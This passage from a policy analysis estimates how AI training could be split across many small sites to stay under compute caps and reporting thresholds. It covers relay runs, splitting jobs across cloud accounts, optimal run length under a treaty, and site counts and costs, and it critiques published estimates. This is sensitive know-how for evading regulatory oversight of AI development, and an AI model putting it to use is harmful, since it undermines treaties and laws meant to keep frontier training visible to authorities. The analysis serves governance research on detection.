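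Google also mixed two generations of its chips, which made the slowest group 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and then added further variation in speed. When every group had to wait for the others, the system did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When groups didn't have to wait, it did useful work 100 per cent of the time, and the text score was slightly higher, at 55.3 per cent instead of 54.4. A developer who could only get a mixture of chips would therefore lose less than with older methods, but this test used a small model and only 26 billion tokens.

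### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the machines don't have to calculate gradients. They run the current model on problems and send their attempts to the machines that train it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way with contributors around the world, who could join without approval.

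Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines that took part in the run, which started from QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If all the attempts at a problem were equally good or bad, they didn't show what to change, so the developers discarded them and generated more. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as training.

The contributors did not have to wait for each new version of the model. In this kind of asynchronous training, machines often generate attempts with weights two to five steps out of date while downloading newer ones.

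An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, which a 100 Mbit/s connection can send in a few milliseconds. The weights are much larger. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 512 gigabits, which takes 85 minutes to download on the same connection. A site that kept using one version until the next had arrived would be up to 170 minutes behind. To keep that site within five steps of the latest version, the developer would have to make each step last at least 34 minutes. A thousand steps would then take 24 days, so ordinary connections would slow the run but not prevent it.

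A site that only generates attempts also needs less memory. It needs about 2 bytes per parameter for the weights, plus working space, while training needs 14 or more. Sixteen H100s could therefore run a model with several hundred billion parameters but train one with only 70 to 80 billion.

INTELLECT-2 is evidence that the system works, but weaker evidence that it can produce a much more capable model. Its starting model, QwQ-32B, was already a reasoning model that Alibaba had trained with reinforcement learning, so most of the finished model's ability came from earlier work. Spreading out generation also has a practical limit. If the training machines all had to fit at one site with 16 H100s, and generation used four times as much compute as training, the whole run could use only about 80 H100-equivalents. A larger run would need more generation for each training step, or several training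 sites using low-communication methods. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, which suggests that a central run was still more convenient, though not that a scattered one would have failed.

How much this matters for compute caps depends on how developers divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which they seldom publish. If reinforcement learning took half of the total and generation took four-fifths of that half, 40 per cent of the compute could be spread over many sites without frequent exchanges between them. The other 60 per cent would still face the communication and memory limits of ordinary training.

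Scattered reinforcement learning poses the greatest problem for a cap when a developer starts from an existing open model and can skip pre-training. This helps explain why MIRI's draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training. Epoch AI notes that the speed of generation depends mainly on how fast chips can read from memory, so their arithmetic units are often idle. An hour of generation therefore adds fewer FLOP to the total than an hour of pre-training on the same chip, and a FLOP limit restricts it less tightly.

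### The gap to the frontier

Measured against the projected frontier of October 2026, about 4×10^27 FLOP, Covenant-72B falls short by a factor of more than 8,000.

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

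Runs since then have not kept up that pace. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, or roughly fivefold growth a year. At 20-fold growth a year, a run in March 2026 would have reached about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total. Pluralis-8B finished three months later and was much smaller. A few runs do not establish a new trend, but at fivefold growth the gap to the frontier would not close.

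Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the main limit, but it doubts whether volunteers can gather enough chips. It described Covenant AI's network as the largest active one, with a useful output of 9×10^17 FLOP per second, 300 times less than the largest datacentres. That output looks too high, because the published batch sizes and timings for Covenant-72B imply about 7×10^16 FLOP per second. At Epoch AI's figure, the whole run would have taken only six days. On the lower estimate, the largest datacentres are about 4,000 times faster than the network.

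Epoch AI looked at two existing networks to judge how large such networks could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training compute. The comparison is generous because it assumes that volunteers would contribute at the peak rate throughout and that all of their computing would go into useful training.

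Bitcoin gives a much higher figure, since its network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the same money would buy an AI datacentre of around one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much people will invest in a scattered network that pays them. An AI training network would have to offer similar rewards to attract as much investment.

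From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It expects this to allow three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20-fold a year, however, the networks would reach that limit in only about one to three years, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that volunteers are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

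Decentralized runs could exceed a low compute cap without catching up to frontier runs. A run using slightly more than twice the compute of Covenant-72B would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, and a network with Folding@home's peak output could reach that total in less than five days.

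## Passing a run from site to site, and how long a run can last

A developer whose sites can't exchange data quickly enough to train together could have them take turns. In a relay run, one site trains for a while, saves its progress and sends it to the next site, which continues the training. This almost removes the communication problem, but a relay trains no faster than a single site. Without many sites working at once, the amount of training a developer could do therefore depends on how long anyone would be willing to keep a run going.

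### Sites that take turns

To take over a run, a site needs the weights and the optimiser state, which take up about 10 bytes per parameter in the formats that DeepSeek used. Rahman assigns a model of at most 91 billion parameters to a site with 16 H100s. At that size, the site would need 910 GB of data, which takes about 20 hours to send at 100 Mbit/s. A relay needs this transfer only when the run changes site, while the replicas in a split run may exchange data every ten minutes. If each site trained for a month, the transfers would take up less than 3 per cent of the time. A relay also has only one copy of the model, so it loses no quality through replicas drifting apart.

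The drawback of a relay is that only one site works at a time. Ten sites with 16 H100s each, taking three-month turns, would need two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which is as long as one site would need alone. At any moment, 144 of their 160 chips would be idle. If they worked in parallel without losses, they would finish in three months. A relay doesn't allow a larger model either, because each site has to hold the whole model during its turn.

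A developer could instead move the chips themselves, and would then need only one set of 16. Moving them would not increase the number of operations they could perform, and they would do no work while packed, in transit or waiting for installation. If each month included three lost days, the run of two and a half years would take nearly 2.8 years.

### Which rules a relay can defeat

A relay helps a developer only against rules that apply to each job, account or place separately. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe a relay on rented chips, in which the developer divides a run into successive jobs, each below the reporting threshold, and spreads them across different accounts or cloud companies. They consider this the most straightforward and economically feasible form of compute structuring, because the training hardly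 changes technically.

If a rule limits the compute used per job but allows very large clusters, a developer can split a run into consecutive jobs and lose almost no time. About 40,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Four consecutive 25-day jobs on clusters of that size would do the same work, but each would use only 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so none would trigger a rule that applied at 10^26 FLOP per job. The developer gains much less from a relay under a low registration threshold, because the threshold limits the speed of every site and the sites run one at a time.

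A relay does not avoid a cap on a model's cumulative compute, such as California's threshold. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes a similar rule, under which the total for a fine-tuned model includes the training of the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of its data. The total for a distilled model, which is trained on a larger model's output, would also include the larger model's total. Ten sites that each did a tenth of a run would produce the same total as one site that did all of it. The authorities would still have to link the jobs, which Seferis and Fist propose to do by adding up each customer's successive workloads.

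### Why a later start can overtake a long run

A ten-year training run is physically possible, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) makes the usual argument against it, which is economic. Chips of a given speed get cheaper, algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, and budgets rise. A later start leaves less time to train but brings more progress per day, so a very long run ends up behind a shorter one that began after it.

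Suppose that the developer needs the model by a deadline d years from now and starts after t years. If the useful training that a developer can buy per day grows at a rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gt) × (d − t)

The first factor rises as the developer waits and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives g(d − t) = 1. The best length for the run, T = d − t, is therefore 1/g. With separate growth rates for hardware, software and investment, this becomes

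T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

These are logarithmic rates, so something that grows threefold a year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, and not 2 or 3. Rahman uses recent growth of 1.37 times a year for the computing speed that a dollar buys, 3 times for algorithms and 3.5 times for spending on frontier training:

T = 1/(0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

At these rates, a developer with a deadline a year away gets one unit of useful training by starting at once. Waiting seven and a half months and training for the remaining four and a half gives almost two units. Waiting eleven months gives slightly less than one, because too little time is left to train.

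The formula also applies to a developer with a fixed target and no deadline. If reaching the target would take longer than T today, the developer would finish sooner by waiting for better tools. But a run twice as long as T still provides 74 per cent as much useful training by a given deadline as a run of the best length, so 4.5 months is a poor guide to the longest run a developer would accept.

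The formula assumes that the developer buys all the chips at the start. In practice, a developer can save a run and resume it on different hardware. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* notes that developers routinely save their progress in case of a crash, and can resume even after improving the learning method. A developer who can add chips as money comes in has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. For this reason, Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its updated estimate and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. A May 2026 update to Sevilla and colleagues' article added a case in which the developer can add chips during the run but must keep the original algorithm. With Rahman's growth rates, that case gives a little over six months.

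Past training runs support a limit of this size more than they support the reasoning behind it. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written in 2023 during a mentorship programme held with Epoch AI, analysed up to 95 training runs and found none longer than six months. But the chips used were on average two and a half years out of date, and developers could usually have got more computation per dollar by training for longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the author that they don't plan runs around future hardware because its progress is too hard to predict. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects them to reach roughly nine months around 2027.

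### Two years under a treaty

A treaty that slowed AI progress would weaken the case for waiting. After corresponding with the drafters of MIRI's treaty, Rahman assumes that hardware would improve by 6 per cent a year, algorithms by 50 per cent and budgets by 3 per cent:

T = 1/(0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years, or 740 days

Allowing the developer to add chips during the run makes little difference here. The formula added in May 2026 gives about 766 days.

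Software accounts for 82 per cent of the sum, so the two-year limit depends mostly on a guess about how well a research ban would work. The treaty is meant to stop such research completely, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The limit would fall to about 15 months if algorithms still doubled in efficiency every year, and rise to 3.2 years if they improved by only 25 per cent a year. A more successful research ban would therefore make very long runs more attractive to anyone who breaks the treaty.

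This matters most for a developer with one site, or with several that take turns. Neither better chips nor a bigger budget makes such a site faster, because the registration threshold fixes its capacity in H100-equivalents. The developer therefore gains from waiting only if algorithms improve. If the formula includes only software progress, the limit is about 900 days, almost exactly what one site needs to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A 740-day run at one site would stay below the treaty's ban, but that limit assumes gains from better chips and bigger budgets, which a single site doesn't get.

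The assumption of smooth growth is also weak, but in the opposite direction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a developer learned of a similar advance one year into a 740-day run, it would do better to start again, because the new run would take about 103 days and the old one another 375. The risk of such a discovery is a reason to avoid long runs, as are the failures and software errors that Sevilla and colleagues mention. Rahman's limit is also about four times the length of the longest run in the 2023 analysis.

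Seferis and Fist choose a figure between the two cases, assuming that developers will accept about 18 months at most. They consider a detection system effectively safe if it forces a run to take three years or more, because by then other developers will have moved well ahead. That reasoning fits today's competitive conditions, but if a treaty had halted everyone else, a model that took three years to train might still be the most capable in existence.

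For the same reason, 740 days is the wrong limit for the laws now in force. The EU and California regulate developers while progress is fast, and at that pace the formula gives a limit of between four and nine months. Rahman still applies the 740-day limit to their thresholds and finds that 34 sites could reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. If a treaty had slowed progress enough for 740 days to be the right limit, the treaty's own cap of 10^24 FLOP would apply first.

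### Shorter runs need more sites

If splitting caused no losses, halving the length of a run would double the number of sites needed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 13 sites over 740 days, 25 over a year or 50 over six months. In practice the number grows faster, because each additional replica makes the others slightly less useful. Epoch AI estimates that a run needs 1.5 times as much compute with eight replicas as with one, and about six times as much with 10,000. At that rate, halving the time takes about 2.4 times as many sites.

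Rahman's simulation implies a steeper increase. Its 101-site configuration reaches 2.1×10^25 FLOP in 740 days, so it would reach about 10^25 in one year. Cutting the time for a 10^25 FLOP run from two years to one therefore roughly triples the number of sites, from 34 to about 100. The table's 740-day column gives Rahman's results. The other columns extend them, assuming efficiency keeps falling with the number of sites at about the same pace as between Rahman's configurations.

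| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites for 740 days | Sites for one year | Sites for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | about 4 | about 9 |
| 10^25 | 34 | about 100 | about 270 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | about 11,000 | about 25,000 |

The last row is the least certain because it is based on only two configurations that split each replica between a pair of sites. The 10^25 row uses sites with GH200 chips, which exceed the memory limit now in MIRI's draft.

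These figures contradict Rahman's claim that even at six months the configurations exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins. Rahman selected the cheapest hardware that would reach each target in 740 days, so the configurations have little spare capacity. In six months, the two sites meant to break the 10^24 limit would reach about 3×10^23 FLOP, and the 34 sites meant for 10^25 would reach 2.5×10^24. The claim holds only for a configuration designed for a much higher target. A six-month run past the treaty's limit still looks feasible, but would need about nine sites.

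Whether a developer who feared discovery would choose a shorter run depends on how discovery happens. If inspectors are equally likely to find any site in any month, the risk depends on the number of sites multiplied by the time they operate. For 10^25 FLOP, that product is 69 site-years for a 740-day run, about 100 for a one-year run and about 135 for a six-month run. A shorter run would then be riskier. It would also involve more purchases and more people who know about the project and might report it.

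Other risks grow mainly with time. A member of the small group directing the run could leave and talk at any point, and a longer run gives intelligence agencies more time to follow up a lead. Rahman describes both effects and expects at least some developers, including those training the most capable models, to use most of the available time. No past case can confirm this judgement about motives, but the site counts support it for large runs. A developer aiming for 10^26 FLOP would need thousands more sites to save a year, while one aiming just past 10^24 would need about two more.

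## What a split run loses and what its hardware costs

The site counts for 740-day runs come from Rahman's model, which estimates how much of the sites' work turns into training progress and what the hardware would cost. Its hardware cost estimates range from $1.6 million for a run just over the draft treaty's limit to $3.8 billion for one equivalent to 10^26 FLOP on a central cluster.

### How the model works

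Rahman starts with throughput, the number of operations that the chips perform on training, and multiplies it by an efficiency, η, to get the local-equivalent compute:

C_local = C_throughput × η

If η is 0.4, a central cluster could make the same progress with 40 per cent of the operations. Four penalties make up η:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first, η_H, accounts for the progress lost when replicas exchange data infrequently. It equals 1 − α log10(H), where H is the number of inner steps between exchanges and α shrinks as the model grows. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so replicas that exchange every 50 steps keep 91 per cent of their progress. Rahman expects this penalty to be between 2 and 10 per cent in most runs.

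The penalty for compressing the exchanges, η_comp, is only 1 per cent at 150-fold compression. Rahman first assumed 16-fold compression and raised the compression ratio after Covenant-72B's results came out.

The number of replicas usually matters most, because replicas drift apart and averaging them can make the model worse. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, whose midpoint may be on the hill between the valleys. The replica penalty, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 for a few sites to 0.15 for hundreds.

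The last factor, η_act, applies only if a replica's layers are divided between sites, which then have to compress the activations they send. A separate penalty, χ, converts local-equivalent compute into quality-adjusted compute when the model is too small for the amount of text:

C_quality = C_local × χ

### The experiments behind the replica penalty

The main source for the replica penalty is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. The researchers trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight replicas that exchanged data every 30 steps. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each configuration. They then used formulas derived from the results to choose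 settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
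| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Closing even these small gaps in loss takes a lot of compute. In the study's formula for data parallelism, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is model size. When training text grows in step with model size, compute (C) grows with the square of N, so loss is proportional to roughly C^−0.048. Offsetting a 1 per cent higher loss therefore takes about 23 per cent more compute. By this conversion, eight replicas needed 2.2 times as much compute as data parallelism to reach the same loss at 35 million parameters, and 1.26 times as much at 2.4 billion.

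The penalty clearly shrank as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence beyond that size is thinner. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each number of replicas. These formulas predict that DiLoCo with four replicas would overtake data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still 0.3 per cent behind. The researchers didn't tune the two largest models individually, which may explain some of the shortfall.

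They also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo results, with M as the number of replicas:

L = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Under the formula, each doubling of M, the number of replicas, raises the loss by 0.8 per cent at every model size, but the measured increase shrinks as models grow. Another formula, in which the number of replicas changes how much a larger model helps, better predicted the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter models. Charles and colleagues leave open which formula is right, and they tested none of them with more than eight replicas.

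Epoch AI's rule that eight replicas need 1.5 times as much compute as one comes from the same study. If compute rises by the same factor each time the number of replicas grows eightfold, M replicas need M^0.195 times as much compute as one, which gives the factor of six for 10,000 replicas. The joint formula above implies a factor of nearly nine, while replacing 1.5 with the factor of 1.26 at 2.4 billion parameters gives 2.8. Estimates for 10,000 replicas based on the same experiments therefore differ threefold, and Epoch AI itself calls its extrapolation naive.

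Rahman's model is more pessimistic than Epoch AI's rule, and the gap widens as sites are added:

| Sites | Efficiency, Epoch AI's rule | Efficiency, Rahman's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 7 | 68% | 60% |
| 34 | 50% | 37% |
| 101 | 41% | 26% |
| 625 | 28% | 15% |

Rahman's figures also include the penalties for rare exchanges and compression, which together come to roughly 7 per cent. These penalties account for nearly all of the difference at two sites and more than half of it at seven, but only about a quarter at 34 sites and less beyond that. The model implies that training a 160-billion-parameter model across seven sites takes 1.67 times as much compute as training it in one cluster. Charles and colleagues found a much lower figure, 1.26 times, for eight replicas of a much smaller model with longer intervals between exchanges. The extrapolations are therefore pessimistic on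 this point, as Rahman says they typically are.

Batch size could have the opposite effect. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows with the number of replicas, M, but only in proportion to M^0.34. Going from 8 replicas to 625 would raise it about 4.4 times, so each replica's share would fall to about one-eighteenth. Sites with such small batches would finish their steps sooner and would have to exchange data more often to keep H the same. If they kept their batches large, each step would use more text than it could benefit from. Rahman's interval stays at 19 steps whether there are 7 sites or 625, which suggests that the batch at each site doesn't shrink.

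### The cost of each target

The next table gives Rahman's cheapest configuration for each target, assuming a 740-day run and 100 Mbit/s connections. Each target is an amount of local-equivalent compute, and a model's name stands for its reported or estimated training compute. The last column compares the hardware cost with that of a single H100 cluster that could do the same training in the same time.

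| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Cost relative to one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10^24 | 7 | 60% | 3.3×10^24 | $6.3 million | 1.9 times |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million | 3 times |
| GPT-4, 2.1×10^25 | 101 | 26% | 7.8×10^24 | $91 million | 4.3 times |
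| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 15% | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million | 12 times |
| GPT-5, 6.6×10^25 | 2,880 | 42% | 1.9×10^25 | $2.3 billion | 35 times |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion | 38 times |

The 10^25 row shows how the calculation works. Each of its 34 sites has 16 GH200s and a useful output of 1.27×10^16 FLOP per second, so in 740 days it performs 8.1×10^23 FLOP. Together, the sites perform 2.75×10^25. With 19 steps between exchanges, η_H is about 0.94 if α is close to its value for the 250-billion-parameter model. Compression leaves 0.99 of the progress. To reach the listed efficiency of 0.37, the replica penalty must be about 0.40:

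2.75×10^25 × 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.40 ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP

More than half of the work is therefore lost because 34 replicas train separately.

For the cost, Rahman multiplies the chip price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the equipment that joins servers into a cluster. A GH200 costs $28,000, so the total is

34 × 16 × $28,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $30.7 million

or about $900,000 per site. A site with 16 H100s, at $25,000 per chip, costs about $807,000. The 625-site row uses older A100s, which cost only $7,000 each and have a lot of memory for their speed. They can't train in 8-bit arithmetic, so each of these sites does half as much work as one with GH200s.

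The draft treaty now includes a memory limit that rules out the GH200 and A100 sites. Rahman estimates that this limit raises the cost of the 10^25 run by roughly half, to about $46 million.

These costs overstate what it would take to exceed a legal threshold. Legal thresholds apply to all operations performed, whether or not they improve the model, whereas Rahman's targets include only effective training. The 625-site run would perform about 2.5×10^26 operations, well over California's threshold of 10^26, for about an eighth of the $3.8 billion listed for that threshold. Exceeding that threshold would take only 124 sites with 16 H100s each, costing about $100 million, and exceeding the EU's would take 13 such sites and about $10 million. The developer would then have broken the law or triggered its duties, though the resulting model would be much weaker than its FLOP total suggests.

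### Why the two largest runs look so efficient

The two largest configurations seem to break the pattern, since the one with 4,706 sites has an efficiency of 39 per cent and the one with 625 sites only 15 per cent. They are also the only ones in the table that divide each replica between two sites.

Multiplying the number of sites by the output of one site and by the efficiency reproduces the local-equivalent compute in the first five rows. For the 4,706 sites it gives

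4,706 × 8.1×10^23 × 0.39 ≈ 1.5×10^27 FLOP

which is 15 times the listed 10^26. The 2,880-site row is also out by a factor of 15.

The compute is missing because the chips would be busy for only about 7 per cent of the run. The overtraining figure supports this. The other rows imply an optimum of nearly 26 tokens per parameter, so a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 51 times the optimal amount would process about 235 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this takes only a fifteenth of the operations that the chips could perform in 740 days.

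The explanation that the sites are waiting for activations is an inference, but another of Rahman's configurations supports it. That configuration splits a 310-billion-parameter model between pairs of sites connected at 10 Mbit/s, and its gap is a factor of 106. If the sites are waiting for activations, a connection ten times slower should make the gap ten times larger. The larger model should partly offset this, because it does more computation for each activation it sends. If the model's width grows with the cube root of its size, the two effects together should make the gap about seven times larger. The gap actually rises from 15 to 106, a factor of 7.1.

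Long waits also explain the high efficiency. Each step takes so long that the sites can finish an exchange within three steps instead of 19, which gives their replicas less time to drift apart. More frequent exchange seems to raise efficiency a lot in the model. At 100 Mbit/s, seven sites that exchange every 19 steps have an efficiency of 60 per cent, while 16 sites with faster connections that exchange every two steps reach 82 per cent. The formula for η_H accounts for only about five points of that difference, so the replica penalty must also depend on the interval.

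The 39 per cent efficiency covers only the work that the chips do. When idle time is included, about 2.6 per cent of the 4,706 sites' capacity becomes effective training. Better compression of activations could reduce the idle time and the cost, but by less than a factor of 15, because faster steps would mean more steps between exchanges and the replicas would drift further apart.

### Would the result be a frontier model?

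The quality-adjusted figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. They also don't support the reference to "frontier-level models" in MIRI's summary of the paper.

For $3.8 billion, a developer would get 2.1×10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, about the same as the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is 1/24 of the estimate for Grok 4 and about 1/190 of the projected frontier for October 2026. A central cluster costing about $21 million could do as much useful training in the same 740 days.

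Going from the 34-site run to the 4,706-site run multiplies the cost by 124 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3, because most of the extra compute goes into overtraining a 180-billion-parameter model.

The comparison with GPT-5 supports the claim better. The 2,880-site run matches the estimate for GPT-5 in local-equivalent compute, and GPT-5 was still recent when Rahman published the paper in May 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size, so outsiders cannot apply the same overtraining penalty to it. If GPT-5 is also a small model trained on a lot of text, its quality-adjusted compute would be lower than 6.6×10^25 FLOP too.

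The overtraining penalty may also overstate the split run's loss. Rahman's overtraining ratios are based on all the text that the sites process, including the part that the other penalties have already discounted. Counting only the remaining text would reduce the overtraining from 51 times to about 20 times. The penalties for similar ratios in other rows suggest that the quality-adjusted compute would then be almost 4×10^25 FLOP. That would still be less than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, even without subtracting anything for the harm from repeating text.

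Better algorithms don't close the gap either. A developer starting today could train a better model than GPT-4 with the same compute, but frontier companies can use those algorithms too. The claim would be more reasonable if a treaty had stopped everyone else from training large models, since even 2.1×10^25 FLOP is 21 times the limit in the draft.

### How much connection speed matters

Rahman also calculated the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute at different connection speeds. The Chinese and American average speeds are for April 2026.

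| Connection | Sites | Steps between exchanges | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | 4 | 42% | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | 61 | 15% | $119 million |
| Chinese average (207 down, 47 up) | 38 | 25 | 33% | $34 million |
| American average (310 down, 57 up) | 34 | 20 | 36% | $31 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | 19 | 37% | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | 7 | 54% | $19 million |
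| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | 2 | 82% | $13 million |

At 1 Gbit/s, the split run would cost only about 30 per cent more than a single cluster. Faster connections help mainly by letting the replicas exchange updates more often. Rahman notes that a good internet connection is cheap compared with each site's hardware, so a well-funded developer would have little reason to accept 100 Mbit/s. For such a developer, $13 million may be a better estimate than $31 million.

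The cheaper run wouldn't produce a better model, though. At 300 Mbit/s and above, the lowest-cost sites use H100s and hold only 91 billion parameters. A run across these sites would reach 4.5×10^24 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute at 300 Mbit/s and 5.7×10^24 at 1 Gbit/s, compared with 6.4×10^24 for the 34-site run.

Cutting the connection speed from 100 to 30 Mbit/s nearly quadruples the cost. At 10 Mbit/s, the cheapest option is to split each replica between two sites, which then sit idle about 99 per cent of the time.

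All of these figures seem to be based on each site downloading a single combined message, however many sites take part. If each of 34 sites instead downloaded every message separately, as Covenant-72B's participants did, each exchange at 100 Mbit/s would take about 17 times as long. That is equivalent to using a 6 Mbit/s connection, which is slower than any in the table. The $31 million estimate therefore depends on an efficient way to merge compressed messages.

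### Electricity, buildings and staff

Rahman's costs cover only hardware. As a rough estimate of the other costs, a site that draws 20 kilowatts, including cooling, would use about 355,000 kilowatt-hours over 740 days, which would cost $53,000 at 15 cents each. Space at $3,000 a month would add $73,000. If one technician paid $150,000 a year could look after 15 sites, each site's share would be about $20,000 over the same period. The total is about $146,000 per site, a little under a fifth of an H100 site's hardware cost.

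The run also needs people to write the software, prepare the text and correct problems during training. Ten engineers at $400,000 a year would cost about $8 million over the two years. With these assumptions, and about twice as much electricity for sites with 50 A100s, the totals are:

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware | Electricity, space and technicians | Engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
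| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | $0.3 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | $5 million | $8 million | $44 million |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | $441 million | $125 million | $8 million | $574 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $8 million | $4.5 billion |

Salaries are the largest cost of the smallest run. Cutting the team to three would lower the total to about $4 million, but hardware would still account for less than half of it. The extra costs matter much less for large runs. The electricity estimate for the 4,706 sites is probably too high because idle chips use less power, but ten engineers are probably too few for a network of that size. The developer could recover some of the hardware cost by selling the chips afterwards.

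Repairs could require more technicians. Rahman cites Meta's experience with Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 34 sites together would have a failure about every four days. There would be about 36 failures a day across the 4,706 sites, which have over 75,000 chips in total.

### How far the estimates go beyond the evidence

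Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Applying these penalties to the configurations means extrapolating by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. Covenant-72B is a useful check at 72 billion parameters, but it averaged about 17 participants per round, so it is little help in predicting what happens with hundreds.

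The result for the smallest target, 10^24 FLOP, depends least on this extrapolation. Two H100 sites would reach it in 740 days at any efficiency above 62 per cent, and the estimated efficiency is 80 per cent. If efficiency fell below 62 per cent, a third site would be needed, adding about $800,000 to the cost.

For 10^25 FLOP, the number of sites and their cost depend on the replica penalty. If the other penalties stay the same, Epoch AI's rule reduces the number of GH200 sites from 34 to about 25 and the cost to $23 million. With the smaller penalty that Charles and colleagues measured at 2.4 billion parameters, the run would need about 19 sites, costing $17 million. The penalty was also small in Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo test with 16 replicas. By the same conversion, making up for the test's slightly higher loss would take about 20 per cent more compute than data parallelism. These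 results favour the developer, but they would matter less than the losses if the sites couldn't combine their messages efficiently.

Estimates are least certain for runs that divide replicas between sites, because the penalty for compressing activations is based on few experiments. Rahman finds that using more cautious penalty values reduces the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run by 49 per cent. For a replica spread over eight sites, the cautious penalty corresponds to an increase in loss of just under 3 per cent. Obeidi and colleagues measured increases of 2 to 6 per cent in small models, so the cautious values may be more accurate than the central ones.

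The overtraining penalty is also uncertain. Rahman notes that the scaling law behind it comes from models with up to 280 billion parameters, trained with up to 6×10^23 FLOP, far less compute than most of these runs would use, and that the error could go in either direction. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo held up well when they trained models on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text, but they used at most four replicas. No published DiLoCo experiment comes close to combining 51-fold overtraining with more than 2,000 replicas, as the $3.8 billion run would.

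## Whether enough untracked chips could be gathered

The $3.8 billion run needs 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each, or about 75,000 chips. That is 0.5 per cent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. But the developer would need chips that no authority could trace to the run, and most of the world's AI chips are in large, well-known datacentres.

### The world stock

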